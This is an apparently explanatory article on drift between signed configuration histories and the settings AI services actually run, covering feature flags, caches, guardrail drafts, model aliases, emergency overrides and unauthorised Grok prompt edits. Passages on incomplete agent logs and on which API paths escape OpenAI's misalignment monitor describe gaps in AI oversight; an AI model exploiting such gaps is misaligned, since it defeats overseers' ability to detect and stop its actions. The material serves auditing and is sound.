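# Drift between recorded configuration history and what AI services run in production

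## What a signed configuration history proves and what it leaves open

Configuration drift is a difference between a computer system's recorded settings and the ones it runs with. It matters for AI services because a model's weights, the numbers set by training, determine only part of what a user gets. The rest depends on settings that an operator can change in minutes, such as the instructions placed ahead of each conversation or the score at which a safety filter blocks a request. Operators often keep these settings in a repository, a store of files with a full history of changes, and sign each change cryptographically. An auditor who wants to know how the service was set up on a given day will start with that history, which is good evidence of what the files contained but much weaker evidence of which settings the servers were using.

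### The settings around the model

The best-known setting is the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed, from 62 vendors. About 58% of the words they could classify dealt with tools and protocols, and about 5% with safety policy. These shares are rough because their classifier sorted only 35 of 48 sampled passages correctly, but they support the paper's conclusion that system prompts are closer to configuration files than to statements of values.

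Safety classifiers are smaller models that screen requests or answers for harmful content. A threshold turns a classifier's score into a decision, and a routing rule determines what happens next. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a rule that passes a request from Claude Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 5 when the biology classifier fires. Anthropic had rewritten the rules behind the classifier and retrained it, which cut this rerouting by about 85% in its tests. A record that held only a threshold would miss such a change, so it should also include the classifier's version. Routing also means that the model a user selects may not be the one that answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, even professional testers could not readily tell which model they had reached.

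Other settings control how long the model reasons before it answers (the reasoning effort) and which tools it may use. The AWS guidance *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management* treats both prompts and tool permissions as part of what defines an agent's behaviour. Any of these settings can be controlled by a feature flag, a named switch that the software checks while the service runs and that can differ by user, region or share of traffic.

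### What a signature covers

Most such repositories use git, a version control system that stores each change as a commit. *What does a PGP signature on a git commit prove?*, an article on the Linux kernel developers' site, explains that a signed commit contains a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the complete set of files, the hash of the previous commit, the names of the author and the committer, and a date. The signature covers all of it. If someone alters a file, its hash changes, which changes the hashes of the whole set and of the commit, so the signature no longer matches. Because each commit includes the hash of the one before, checking the newest signature checks the entire history behind it.

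The signature identifies whoever held the key. According to GitLab's documentation, git stores the author and the committer separately, and signing verifies only the committer. One person's signature also doesn't show that anyone else agreed to the change. Evidence of approval has to come from the platform that hosts the repository, and SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, sets out what that evidence should look like. At the highest level of SLSA's *Source* requirements, two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch, including any edits made during review. The platform must also record who changed the branch, when, and under which controls, at the time of the change. The history is permanent, except that an organisation may remove content for legal or privacy reasons and need not do so publicly.

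A signed configuration history lets an auditor establish that particular people approved an exact text and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that a running server uses that text. Deployment software, caches, live controls and people with access to them can cause a server to load a different value without changing the commit, its hash or its signature. The commit date is also of limited help, because it records only when someone made the commit, and a server may have begun to apply the change an hour later or never.

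### Recorded and effective configuration

The recorded configuration consists of the settings that, according to the signed repository, should be in force at a given time. The effective configuration consists of the settings a server applies to a given request after the software resolves all flags, overrides, defaults and caches. An override here means a value someone sets on the live service that takes precedence over the recorded one.

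The recorded prompt and the text a model receives can differ in form even when nothing is wrong. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, publishes its prompts as templates, with gaps that software fills in before the model receives the text. One name may also cover several texts. On its *System prompts* page, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, which is used in some chats with web search turned off, and says other chats use unpublished versions. Patsakis and colleagues compared five published Claude prompts with their leaked counterparts. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, though nobody has confirmed that the leaks are faithful. This difference in length shows why a record has to identify which text applied to which requests. It isn't evidence of drift, because a public page is not the company's internal repository.

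For example, a chat service might handle 1,000 requests a second with a recorded configuration that has a main system prompt, a classifier that blocks any request scoring 0.60 or above, and a flag that gives 5% of traffic another prompt. Two effective configurations are then legitimate at the same time, because about 950 requests a second get the main prompt and about 50 get the other. If an engineer overrides the threshold on the live service, raising it to 0.80 without recording the change in the repository, requests that score at least 0.60 but below 0.80 are no longer blocked and reach the model. Every signature still verifies because the file in the repository is unchanged and still contains 0.60.

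Drift is any difference between the effective and the recorded configuration, in either direction. The override is a setting that runs without a record. Something similar seems to have happened with Grok in July 2025. xAI had begun publishing its prompts two months earlier, after an edit that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reported as unauthorised. In July, xAI blamed a run of antisemitic answers on certain lines in the prompt. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* notes that one of those lines was missing from the published history, which xAI updated by hand, though xAI's internal records may have been more complete.

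The opposite error is a setting that is recorded but not running. Suppose the team approves a stricter threshold of 0.50, but the rollout stalls and the servers stay at 0.60. An auditor who reads the repository will think the service was more cautious than it was. Financial auditors distinguish these two errors, and Zhao (2026) borrows their terms in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. "Occurrence" means that recorded events happened, and "completeness" means that every event has a record.

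### Integrity is not completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has altered, removed or reordered its entries since they were written, and it is complete if it has an entry for every configuration that was in force. Signatures and hash chains help protect integrity, but people can easily mistake them for proof of completeness.

In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that decides whether AI agents may carry out actions and records each decision in a hash chain, a log in which every entry includes the hash of the one before. Shaw deliberately weakened one version so that the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk, then crashed the database in five runs. Seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared from the log, at least one in every run, but every chain still passed verification because the remaining entries were correctly linked. Shaw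 found the losses only because the clients kept their own records of the decisions they received. The normal version lost nothing, but across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, its log contained 287 decisions whose clients never got an answer and 4,548 that arrived after the client had stopped waiting. An entry showed that the service had made a decision, but not whether the action followed.

An outside party can catch the loss of recent entries by keeping a copy of the newest hash, but no copy can reveal an entry that nobody wrote. Zhao gives a short proof of this for the actions of AI agents, and it also applies to settings. In one possible history of the chat service, the threshold stayed at 0.60 all month. In another, an engineer raised it to 0.80 for an afternoon and logged nothing. The operator's log is byte-for-byte identical in both, so an auditor who reads only that log must reach the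 same verdict in both. "Complete" would be wrong in the second history and "incomplete" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". More signatures or checkpoints of the same log cannot help, because they would also be identical in both histories.

The proof assumes that the audited party writes the log and can leave things out, and that no independent record would differ between the two histories. The proof does not apply if such a record exists. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain kept by an agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. A claim of completeness is also easier to refute than to support. One authenticated request that scored 0.70 and got through while the repository authorised only 0.60 is enough to refute it, but to support it an auditor needs evidence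 that would have exposed any such request.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) points out that ordinary monitoring systems lose records even when no adversary is involved. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a tamper-evident log for AI agents and explicitly states that completeness is not a goal.

### A formal statement of completeness

To compare settings across hundreds of machines, software can reduce each effective configuration to a configuration digest: it writes the settings in a standard form, so that equal settings always give equal bytes, and hashes the result. Let D(s, c, t) be the digest of the configuration that server s applies to a request with context c at moment t. The context covers whatever the flags depend on, such as the user, the region or the slice of traffic. Let A(c, t) be the set of digests that the log authorises for that context at that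 moment, meaning those with an approved entry then in force. The log is complete over a period if

D(s, c, t) ∈ A(c, t) for every server s, every context c and every moment t in the period.

A is a set because the old and new versions of a setting may both be legitimate during a rollout. It depends on the context because some drift would otherwise go undetected. If both prompts were authorised for everyone, somebody could raise the flag from 5% to 50% of traffic and every digest would still be authorised. A also depends on time, so that a server that goes back to last year's settings fails the test even though the log has a valid entry for them.

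In the example, the override produces a digest that is in no authorised set, so the condition fails on every server the override reaches. The stalled rollout is harder to detect, because servers that still apply 0.60 fail only once the log withdraws approval for it. If the rollout period has no end date, both values stay authorised and the condition holds even though the stricter threshold never takes effect. Occurrence therefore needs a separate check that each entry came into force where and when it was supposed to.

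The word "every" makes the definition hard to satisfy. The service handles 86.4 million requests a day, and one server with a stale cache for one minute is enough to break the condition. The digest must also cover every setting that affects behavior, including defaults that nobody wrote down, because two servers with equal digests can still behave differently if they differ in something the digest omits.

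### Changes in behaviour that are not drift

An AI service's behaviour can get worse while its servers apply exactly the settings on record. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding tool in spring 2026 to three deliberate changes. One lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour, but a bug made it do so on every turn. The bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. The third added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with the instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. A drift check would have been right not to flag a reviewed change that reached the servers as written. The fault was in the decision or the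 code, and the remedy is better testing.

Behaviour can also vary when nobody has changed a setting. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) repeatedly sent identical requests to 14 commercial deployments, and 12 of them changed at least one assessment label, for example from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". Eight of the 14 ran at their default sampling, where some randomness is normal, so Suzuki's test on a private server is stronger evidence. When eight senders made requests at once, the full output varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the label on 5. After Suzuki turned on batch invariance, a mode that makes a model's output independent of which requests the server processes together, all 350 outputs were identical. This fits the explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted by Willison,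 that output varies because changes in server load alter the number of requests in a batch.

Whether such variation happens under "unchanged settings" depends on what the operator counts as a setting. Suzuki argues that the recorded configuration should include the type of processor and the server's scheduling options, and batch invariance is also a setting that someone can turn off. A similar question arises in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), where Tschisgale and Wulff gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in its scores. They suggest that one cause may be providers sending requests to compressed models during busy periods. This explanation is unproven, and they tested only one task on one model. If it is right, a routing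 rule caused the rhythms, and the configuration history should include that rule.

The term "behavioral drift" adds to the confusion because it describes changes in what a system does, whether or not they were recorded. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) uses it for unintended changes in a hosted model that can break a customer's application, such as those that occur when the provider updates weights or safety policies behind the same address. The provider may have recorded all of those updates. *RADE* (2026) measures behavioral drift as the probability that two successive versions of a system choose different outcomes for the same request, such as answering or declining. That probability can rise after an approved change and stay at zero after an unrecorded one. For instance, the override in the example changes no outcomes if no test request scores between 0.60 and 0.80.

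Outsiders have difficulty telling drift from an authorised change that was never announced. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far Grok 4 endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the web version, the mean score rose from 33.2 to 71.0 in two weeks of autumn 2025, with no documented version change, while the mean for the API stayed at 24.8. The paper attributes the rise to an unannounced configuration change, which is plausible because only the web score changed. Such a change would be drift if xAI's own record did not authorise the new settings at the time, but testing the chatbot's answers cannot establish whether it did.

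## Listing every way a running setting can change

To judge whether a change log is complete, an operator first needs a list of every way a setting can reach a server. Starting from a server works better than starting from the repository, because several of these routes leave no record in the repository. The operator can list each value the software reads while handling a request, find where that value comes from, and then find every person and program that can write to that source.

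Suppose the chat service with the 0.60 threshold runs on 400 servers, each handling about 2.5 of the service's 1,000 requests per second. The servers take the classifier threshold from a dynamic configuration service and the system prompts from a feature-flag platform. A cloud provider supplies an extra filter, which the team manages in a web console, and another company hosts the model.

### Dynamic configuration services

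A dynamic configuration service sends new settings to running servers without a new software release. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes one of the best-documented early examples. Thousands of engineers then changed Facebook's configuration thousands of times a day. The configuration controlled which users saw a new feature, how traffic moved between regions and when an alert fired, and engineers also used it to update machine learning models.

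An engineer edited the code that generated the setting. Automatic validators checked the result, a colleague reviewed it, and a testing tool ran a canary test, which tried it on some live servers for about ten minutes. Committing the change to the shared git repository took about 5 seconds. A program that watched the repository took another 5 seconds to copy the change into the distribution system, which took about 4.5 seconds to deliver it to hundreds of thousands of servers. Each server ran a proxy, a small helper program that saved the setting to disk and passed it to applications.

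The canary test in this sequence came before the commit. One test plan in the paper used 20 servers and then a full cluster of thousands. For the minutes that the test ran, users whose requests reached the test servers got a value that was not yet in the shared repository. If the test failed, the value would not be committed, and only the testing tool's log, if it kept one, could show that the value had run.

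Testing a change before committing it can leave settings running without a record. Airbnb commits first. *Safeguarding Dynamic Configuration Changes at Scale*, by Qiu, Teng and colleagues, describes the company's current system, Sitar. Engineers merge a reviewed change into the main branch, and Sitar then applies it to a limited group of servers and widens the group in stages. The repository is therefore ahead of most servers during a rollout. If someone rolls the change back halfway, the repository still contains the new value, which most servers may never have applied, until someone also reverts the commit.

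Interrupted rollouts are common enough to matter. Meta, Facebook's parent company, requires every code and configuration change to pass a health check, as KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*. The check compares measurements from the changed servers, such as error rates, with fixed limits or with the same measurements from unchanged servers. Most of Meta's deployment systems automatically roll back a change that fails the check, and the rest pause and alert an engineer. False alarms also trigger these rollbacks and pauses, which leaves more changes half-deployed, according to the paper. Over one year Meta cut its false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%.

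*Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, an article from the @Scale engineering conference, explains why harmless changes get stuck. A change has to pass the test of every service it might affect, so the chances of passing each test multiply. In the article's hypothetical case, three tests together let a safe change through 86% of the time, and adding three more lowers that to 23%. Meta now skips tests that fail too often on harmless changes. The article also reports that over 99% of Meta's thousands of services get their running settings from one system, which receives several sets of changes a second at peak.

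Before Meta automated these tests, engineers ran them by hand. In @Scale's example, an engineer overrides a value on one of a service's twelve servers, watches that server and then has to remove the override. If the engineer forgets, that server keeps the test value, and an auditor who inspects only the other eleven won't find it.

#### Caches between the store and the request

After a value reaches the central store, it must still be copied to each running service. *Sitar-agent*, by Teng, Qiu and colleagues, describes how this works in Sitar, Airbnb's configuration system. A helper program called the agent runs beside each copy of a service. When a copy starts, the agent downloads a snapshot of the settings, which Sitar makes every hour, and fetches any newer changes from Sitar. It then checks for changes every 10 seconds and writes them to a local disk. A library inside the application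 detects when the file has changed and refreshes its own copy in memory. Sitar also caches its replies for 10 seconds to reduce load, so they can be slightly out of date.

In this design, a threshold exists in the git repository, the central store, the answer cache, the hourly snapshot, the local disk and the application's memory. Only the copy in memory affects a request. If the chat service used the same intervals, and each delay of up to 10 seconds averaged 5, a server would pick up a new threshold about 10 seconds after Sitar stored it. In the meantime, the 400 servers would handle about 10,000 requests using the old value. A log that allows for a short rollout period accounts for a delay of this size.

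A list of the ways a setting can change doesn't cover a server that stops updating. If the team lowers the threshold from 0.60 to 0.50 after the agent on one server has crashed, that server keeps applying 0.60 to 216,000 requests a day, while the repository and the central store both contain 0.50. Designers of configuration systems accept this risk deliberately. Airbnb prefers a slightly stale value to an unreadable one, according to Teng and colleagues, and Facebook's applications could read an outdated value from disk even if every other part of the configuration system had failed.

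The waiting time also depends on the product and how the operator has set it up. AWS's agent for its AppConfig service caches settings and polls for updates every 45 seconds by default, according to AWS's instructions for local testing. Comet makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Its client library keeps a fetched configuration for 300 seconds by default, according to Comet's *Guaranteed availability*, and goes on using it if a refresh fails. Some applications fetch a prompt only when they start, so they keep the old text until someone restarts them.

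The configuration service may also keep its own version history. AWS's *Configuration bundles* describes immutable snapshots of an agent's prompts, model names and tool descriptions. Each version points to its parent, like a git commit, and the agent reads the bundle while it runs. This record is useful but separate from the repository. An operator that keeps prompts in both places has two histories, and each can pass its own integrity check even when they differ.

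### Feature flags as functions of the request

The configuration services described so far deliver values, while a feature-flag platform delivers rules that the server uses to work out a value for each request. LaunchDarkly, a commercial platform, has a product for AI settings called AgentControl, formerly AI Configs. LaunchDarkly's *Agent Control* explains that a config contains one or more variations, each of which can have its own prompt and model settings.

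A product manager can rewrite the prompt in one variation of the config from a web browser. The edit takes effect immediately and needs no redeployment, according to LaunchDarkly's documentation. LaunchDarkly's client library, which runs inside the application, receives the new data over an open connection or by polling. When a user's request arrives, the application gives the library a context, which is a set of facts such as the user's identifier, location and organisation. The library returns a variation, and the application itself sends the prompt to the model. Because LaunchDarkly never calls the model, its records cannot show whether the application added or removed text before sending the prompt.

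LaunchDarkly's *Config targeting* sets out how the library chooses. If F(c) is the value for a request with context c, then in simplified form:

- F(c) is a fallback value from the application's code if the library has never managed to connect.
- F(c) is the "off variation" if someone has switched the config off.
- Otherwise F(c) comes from the matching target or rule that is first in the evaluation order.
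- If nothing matches, F(c) comes from the default rule.

A rule can also split traffic by percentage. GrowthBook's *Feature flagging for AI models* explains how another vendor's platform does this. The software hashes the user's identifier and uses the result to assign the user to a bucket, so the same user always gets the same variant. For the chat service's 5% flag, let h(u) be the hash of user u, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The user gets the new prompt if h(u) < 0.05. Raising the share to 10% switches users with 0.05 ≤ h(u) < 0.10 to the new prompt and changes nothing for anyone else.

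To work out which prompt a particular user had last Tuesday, an auditor needs the hashing method, the rules in force at the time and the facts the application supplied about the user. A repository entry such as "5% of traffic gets prompt B" omits most of this. Having several flags makes the task harder, because ten flags with two values each allow 1,024 combinations. GrowthBook recommends putting the model name, the prompt and the sampling settings in a single flag, because a team with separate flags cannot be sure which combination a given user has.

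#### Changes to a flag's result without an edit to the flag

F(c) can change without an edit to the config. LaunchDarkly lets customers define segments, which are lists of contexts that many configs can share. If a salesperson adds a company to the "early access" segment, every config that targets the segment may then give that company a different prompt. The change is recorded in the segment's history.

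A change to the application can cause a similar shift. LaunchDarkly skips a rule if the context lacks the attribute the rule tests, even when the test is negative. For example, a rule might give a stricter prompt to users whose region is not Canada. If a new release of the application stops sending the region, the rule no longer matches anyone and those users get the default prompt. ConfigCat's *Feature Flag Evaluation* describes similar behaviour for percentage splits. If the attribute used for the split is missing, the library skips the split and returns the flag's plain final value. In both cases, the change that caused the shift is in the application's code history, where someone auditing safety settings is unlikely to look.

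Even a screenshot of the rules may not show which result a user gets. LaunchDarkly warns that when a user matches more than one individual target, the result follows the evaluation order, which can differ from the order on the screen.

Libraries can also stack several sources of flag values. Datadog's *Local Flag Overrides with the Multi-Provider Pattern* describes a setup in which the software checks each source in turn and uses the first value it finds. If a local, in-memory source comes first, it overrides the platform for any flag it contains. Datadog tells customers to use this setup only outside production. If it gets into production, the platform's dashboard will display a value that the server isn't using.

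#### Who can edit a flag

Flag platforms let more people change a live prompt, and vendors advertise this. LaunchDarkly's *AI Configs* notes that teammates who don't know the codebase can work on messages. A targeting change needs approval only in environments where the customer has required it. Software can also make changes. In a guarded rollout, LaunchDarkly monitors chosen metrics and can automatically restore the previous variation if they get worse.

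GrowthBook points out that changing a prompt or model outside the code leaves no record in the deployment pipeline. It sells feature flags as the solution, and a good flag platform does keep a history of edits, but that history isn't in the repository. Many teams have also built their own version of a flag platform, according to *You Accidentally Built a Feature-Flag System for Prompts*, an April 2026 blog post on tianpan.co. A database table or storage bucket that servers poll for prompts has the same effect, usually without an audit log. Even when the prompts are in git, the commits show who edited a prompt but not which users received it. An inventory should include these tables and buckets, even if nobody in the company calls them flags.

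### Default values in the client

The fallback value is worth listing separately in the inventory because it can take effect when nobody has changed anything. LaunchDarkly requires developers to supply a fallback each time their code requests a flag's value, so two parts of an application can have different fallbacks for the same flag. According to LaunchDarkly's developer guide, its library returns the fallback before it has finished starting, when it cannot connect, when it is in offline mode, and when the flag has been deleted or never existed.

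When the flag platform is unreachable, servers that had already connected keep using the last data they received, and newly started ones use the fallback until they can connect, as LaunchDarkly's support pages explain. Suppose an outage lasts an hour and the chat service replaces 40 of its 400 servers just after it begins, as it might on any busy day. The 360 older servers still give 95% of their users the main prompt and 5% the other one. The 40 new servers give everybody the fallback, a prompt that a developer typed into the code perhaps a year ago. They handle a tenth of the traffic, so about 360,000 requests get the old prompt before the platform returns.

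The flag platform's change history for that hour is empty because nobody edited a rule. The application's repository contains the fallback text as an argument in a program, so an auditor who reads only the configuration files will miss it. The servers may have logged connection warnings, which could be the only dated evidence that the fallback was in use.

Switching a flag off can have the same result. When a GrowthBook flag is off, the library returns the default from the code. This restores what GrowthBook calls the previous known-good configuration only if developers have updated the default with each approved change. If they haven't, switching the flag off in an emergency brings back a prompt that may lack months of corrections. LaunchDarkly automatically creates an off variation for every AgentControl config. For its ordinary flags, the library returns the coded fallback if the customer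 has not chosen an off variation.

### Consoles and movable labels

Cloud providers let customers edit safety settings in a web console. Bedrock Guardrails, an AWS service that filters a model's inputs and outputs, keeps a working draft separate from numbered versions. AWS's *Guardrail API Example* says customers can edit the draft continually. A numbered version is a snapshot of the draft, and AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* tells customers to create one for production and have their application call it.

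If the team follows that advice, a change takes three steps: editing the draft, saving it as a new version (say, version 4), and changing the application's setting from version 3 to version 4. Only the last step affects users, and it leaves a commit if the version number is in the repository.

According to AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration*, a guardrail's version field accepts either a number or the word DRAFT. If an engineer enters DRAFT during testing and leaves it there, every later edit in the console can reach live traffic directly. The guardrail's identifier and the word DRAFT in the repository remain correct even when the filter's contents change.

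The draft can also mislead an auditor. According to AWS's *get-guardrail* reference page, the command returns the draft's settings unless the user names a version. Suppose the chat service runs version 3 and a colleague has loosened a filter in the draft. An auditor who omits the version number will report drift that no user has experienced. If the draft instead matches the approved settings but the application still runs an old version, the auditor will miss the drift.

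Console edits leave a trace elsewhere. AWS's *Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends using CloudTrail, an AWS service that logs activity in a customer's account, to record each configuration change and who made it. The document also warns that prompts, guardrail settings and tool permissions often fall outside the templates customers use to define their other cloud resources, and so need their own versioned store. CloudTrail can show that someone made an edit at 16:20, but someone has to match the edit with a commit or a ticket to find out whether it was approved.

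Prompt-management tools give each saved version of a prompt a fixed number and use a movable label, such as "production", to point to one of them. In ZeroEval's client library, an application asks for a prompt by name and gets whichever version has the "production" tag, unless the developer fixes a version. Statsig's *Prompts & Graders* describes a similar arrangement, in which the application retrieves the version marked "Live". An editor can save version 13, move the label from 12 to 13, and so change the prompt on all 400 servers. The application's code doesn't change, because it asks only for the name. If a repository records only the name or the label, an auditor would also need a dated list of the versions it pointed to.

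The label's history doesn't show exactly when each server started using the new prompt. One client library, whose documentation Tessl reproduces, caches a prompt for 60 seconds by default. After that, it returns the expired prompt for the next request and fetches the new one in the background. This adds very little delay on a busy server. On a server that rarely uses the prompt, the first request after a quiet night can still get the old text, even if the editor moved the label hours earlier.

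### Emergency changes

Operators need a fast route for incidents because a normal review may take longer than users can wait. At Airbnb, responders can use a web portal to send an emergency value that bypasses the usual automated checks and deployment steps. Qiu and colleagues stress that these changes are fully auditable, but the audit trail is in Sitar, which stores the value with a version and a change log. Changes normally go from git to Sitar, so a value entered in the portal has no commit unless someone makes one afterwards.

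The unrecorded rise in the chat service's threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 could begin with an incident. At 02:10 the classifier begins to block harmless questions. The on-call engineer raises the threshold in the portal, and within half a minute all 400 servers have the new value. By 03:00 a colleague has fixed the classifier, complaints have stopped, and the team closes the incident. Somebody still has to return the threshold to 0.60 or record 0.80 in the repository, but this is easy to forget because nothing is visibly broken. If one request in a thousand scores between the two values, the forgotten override lets through an extra 3,600 requests an hour.

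What happens next depends on how the configuration service treats the two sources. If portal values take precedence, 0.80 stays in force indefinitely, and a later commit that sets the threshold to 0.55 will pass review and have no effect. If the latest write wins, the override ends the next time someone merges a change to that file, even to an unrelated line, because the deployment sends the whole file, including the 0.60. If the higher value was still needed, the original problem comes back, and the commit that triggered it appears unrelated to the threshold. Under either rule, the repository has no entry for 0.80.

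AWS gives two examples of how drift starts: a guardrail flag that someone changed during an incident, and an experimental override that nobody reverted. In both, the person who made the change probably had good reason and full permission, so a review of who has access would not find the problem. The inventory should therefore record whether anything forces each emergency value to expire or become a commit.

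Automatic rollbacks belong in the same part of the inventory. When a rollout tool restores last week's prompt, the repository may still list only the new prompt as authorised until someone updates the repository.

### Changes by suppliers

An operator that buys a model or filter from another company depends on settings it cannot see or edit. The simplest case is a model alias, a name that the supplier can point to a new version. An alias usually has no date, or ends in a word such as "latest". The sample configuration in GrowthBook's article instead contains the model name claude-3-sonnet-20240229, whose date identifies one release.

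The supplier releases a new version and points the alias to it. The chat service's servers send the same name as before, but a different model answers. Some suppliers return the exact version with each answer, and an operator that saves this field can date the switch to within seconds. Without that record, the operator may have only the supplier's announcement, if there was one.

Whether this counts as drift depends on what the team recorded. If the team recorded only the alias in its repository, it approved in advance whatever the supplier puts behind that alias, and the recorded and effective settings will still match. If the repository specifies a dated release but a server sends the alias, a comparison can find the difference. Even a dated name shows only what the operator requested. The supplier may still change its own filters, routing or serving software behind that name, and the customer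 has to rely on the supplier's assurance that it hasn't.

Aliases also make rollback less reliable. According to the blog post from tianpan.co, teams routinely restore an old prompt and get different results from before because the model has since changed. The post gives no figures for how often this happens, but restoring one setting restores the earlier configuration only if everything else has stayed the same.

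Suppliers' filters can change more often than models, because new attacks keep appearing. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network company Cisco updates the filters it provides. Every night, software collects reports of new attacks from research papers and security feeds. It scores the reports, and human analysts review those that score above a threshold. If an attack has a recognisable text pattern, an analyst writes a detection rule, which the team tests against a stock of prompts and then releases. Cisco also retrains its detection models, which takes longer. Its stated aim is to deliver updates without interrupting customers' production systems.

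That is sensible for security, but it means a customer may not notice an update. The paper acknowledges that a retrained model can block an input its predecessor allowed, so it recommends a gradual rollout. During the rollout, two customers with identical settings may have different filters.

After a filter update, a question that scored 0.58 last week might score 0.63 and exceed an unchanged threshold of 0.60. The record therefore needs the filter's version as well as the threshold, as with Anthropic's biology classifier. If the supplier doesn't report a version, the inventory should mark that setting as one whose history only the supplier can confirm.

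### Differences between product surfaces

The same model can come with different safeguards depending on how a request reaches it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misread the user's instructions, for instance before it deletes or transfers sensitive data. For the models it covers, the system acts differently depending on which programming interface (API) the customer's software calls.

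OpenAI monitors requests through the Responses API. It can also stop a conversation automatically, but only if the software carries the conversation from one request to the next using persisted reasoning, WebSockets (a standing connection) or OpenAI's own compaction of long conversations. Without any of these, the customer can receive alerts, but the system does not stop the agent. The monitoring does not cover requests through the older Chat Completions API, although other safety checks still apply.

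A customer's developer can therefore change the safeguards without touching a safety setting. Suppose the developer rewrites an application, perhaps for cost or portability, so that it resends the whole conversation with each request and no longer relies on persisted reasoning. After the release, OpenAI can no longer halt that application's agents automatically. The customer's repository contains a commit about conversation handling, and OpenAI's configuration has not changed. Setting up an alert address would not restore the automatic stop.

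The alerts are also a weak substitute for a record, since OpenAI warns that they are not a complete audit history. An alert may not include a reason, and a field that marks a request as paused shows only that OpenAI registered a block, not that the agent stopped. The review runs alongside the agent's work, so the agent may finish an action before the system flags it.

A difference between surfaces becomes a problem for the record when one entry appears to cover them all, but a documented difference is not drift. If the chat service offers a website, a mobile app and an API, "the filter blocks at 0.60" may be true of the website but not of the API, where requests might skip the filter. The context c in the definition of completeness should include the surface, and the inventory should list the surfaces that bypass each safeguard. Such a list would help an operator trace events like the unexplained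 rise in Grok's scores on the web while its API scores stayed level.

### The inventory for the 400 servers

The table applies these routes to the chat service and assumes that the team has turned on the logs its suppliers offer. In two rows, the setting changes without anyone acting at the time. An operator that builds its inventory from a list of people with write access will miss both changes.

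| Route | Who can use it | What it logs | What is in the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal change through the configuration service | Engineers with permission to merge | Commit, review and stored version | The new value, perhaps before all 400 servers apply it |
| Canary test or single-server override | Engineers and testing software | The testing tool's own log, if it keeps one | Nothing, if the test comes before the commit |
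| Stale cache on a server | Nobody; it follows a failed update | At most an error message on that server | The newer value, which the server does not apply |
| Flag rule, segment or percentage | Staff with platform access; automatic rollout tools | The platform's history of edits | Nothing, unless someone exports the rules |
| Fallback value in the client | Nobody at the time; a developer wrote it earlier | Perhaps a connection warning | The text, inside application code |
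| Console edit to a guardrail draft | Staff with rights in the cloud account | Account activity log, with the editor's identity | The guardrail's identifier and the word DRAFT |
| Moving a prompt label | Anyone who can publish prompts | The prompt tool's history, if it covers labels | The prompt's name or label |
| Emergency change | On-call engineers | The configuration service's change log | The old value, until someone copies the new one back |
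| Supplier moves a model alias | The supplier | The supplier's records; perhaps a version in each answer | The alias |
| Supplier updates a filter | The supplier | The supplier's release records | The filter's name and the team's threshold |
| Request arrives by another surface or API | Users and application developers | Request logs, if they include the surface | Often a single entry that appears to cover every surface |

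## What published incidents show about the causes and duration of divergence

Published incidents show which of these routes have failed in practice, how long the failures lasted and who noticed them. Companies rarely publish the internal configuration history that would settle what was on record, so classifying an incident usually means relying on the company's own account. Three classes cover the cases:

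- An unrecorded change takes effect without an approved entry in the record.
- A recorded change not applied as intended, or misapplied change, has an approved entry, but some servers or requests get different settings.
- A recorded change with unexpected effects reaches the servers as approved and then causes a problem that nobody foresaw.

Unrecorded and misapplied changes are drift, but a change with unexpected effects is not.

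### Unrecorded changes to Grok's prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change circumvented xAI's review process for prompts, according to the company statement that VentureBeat published. Users noticed because the bot raised the topic in answers to unrelated questions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that xAI fixed the problem after a few hours but did not explain how the change had at first gone unnoticed. xAI published no figure for the share of replies affected.

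Whoever made the change may have committed it to the repository without a review or edited the live service directly. Either counts as unrecorded, because only approved log entries are authorised. An auditor would find the commit much easier to detect, since the repository history shows that it had no reviewer, while a live edit doesn't appear there.

xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. That may be the episode Igor Babuschkin of xAI described in a now-deleted post, which Willison's *14 posts tagged “grok”* reproduces. In Babuschkin's account, an employee pushed a prompt change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. After the May incident, xAI promised to stop employees from changing prompts without review, to set up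 a round-the-clock monitoring team and to publish the prompts on GitHub.

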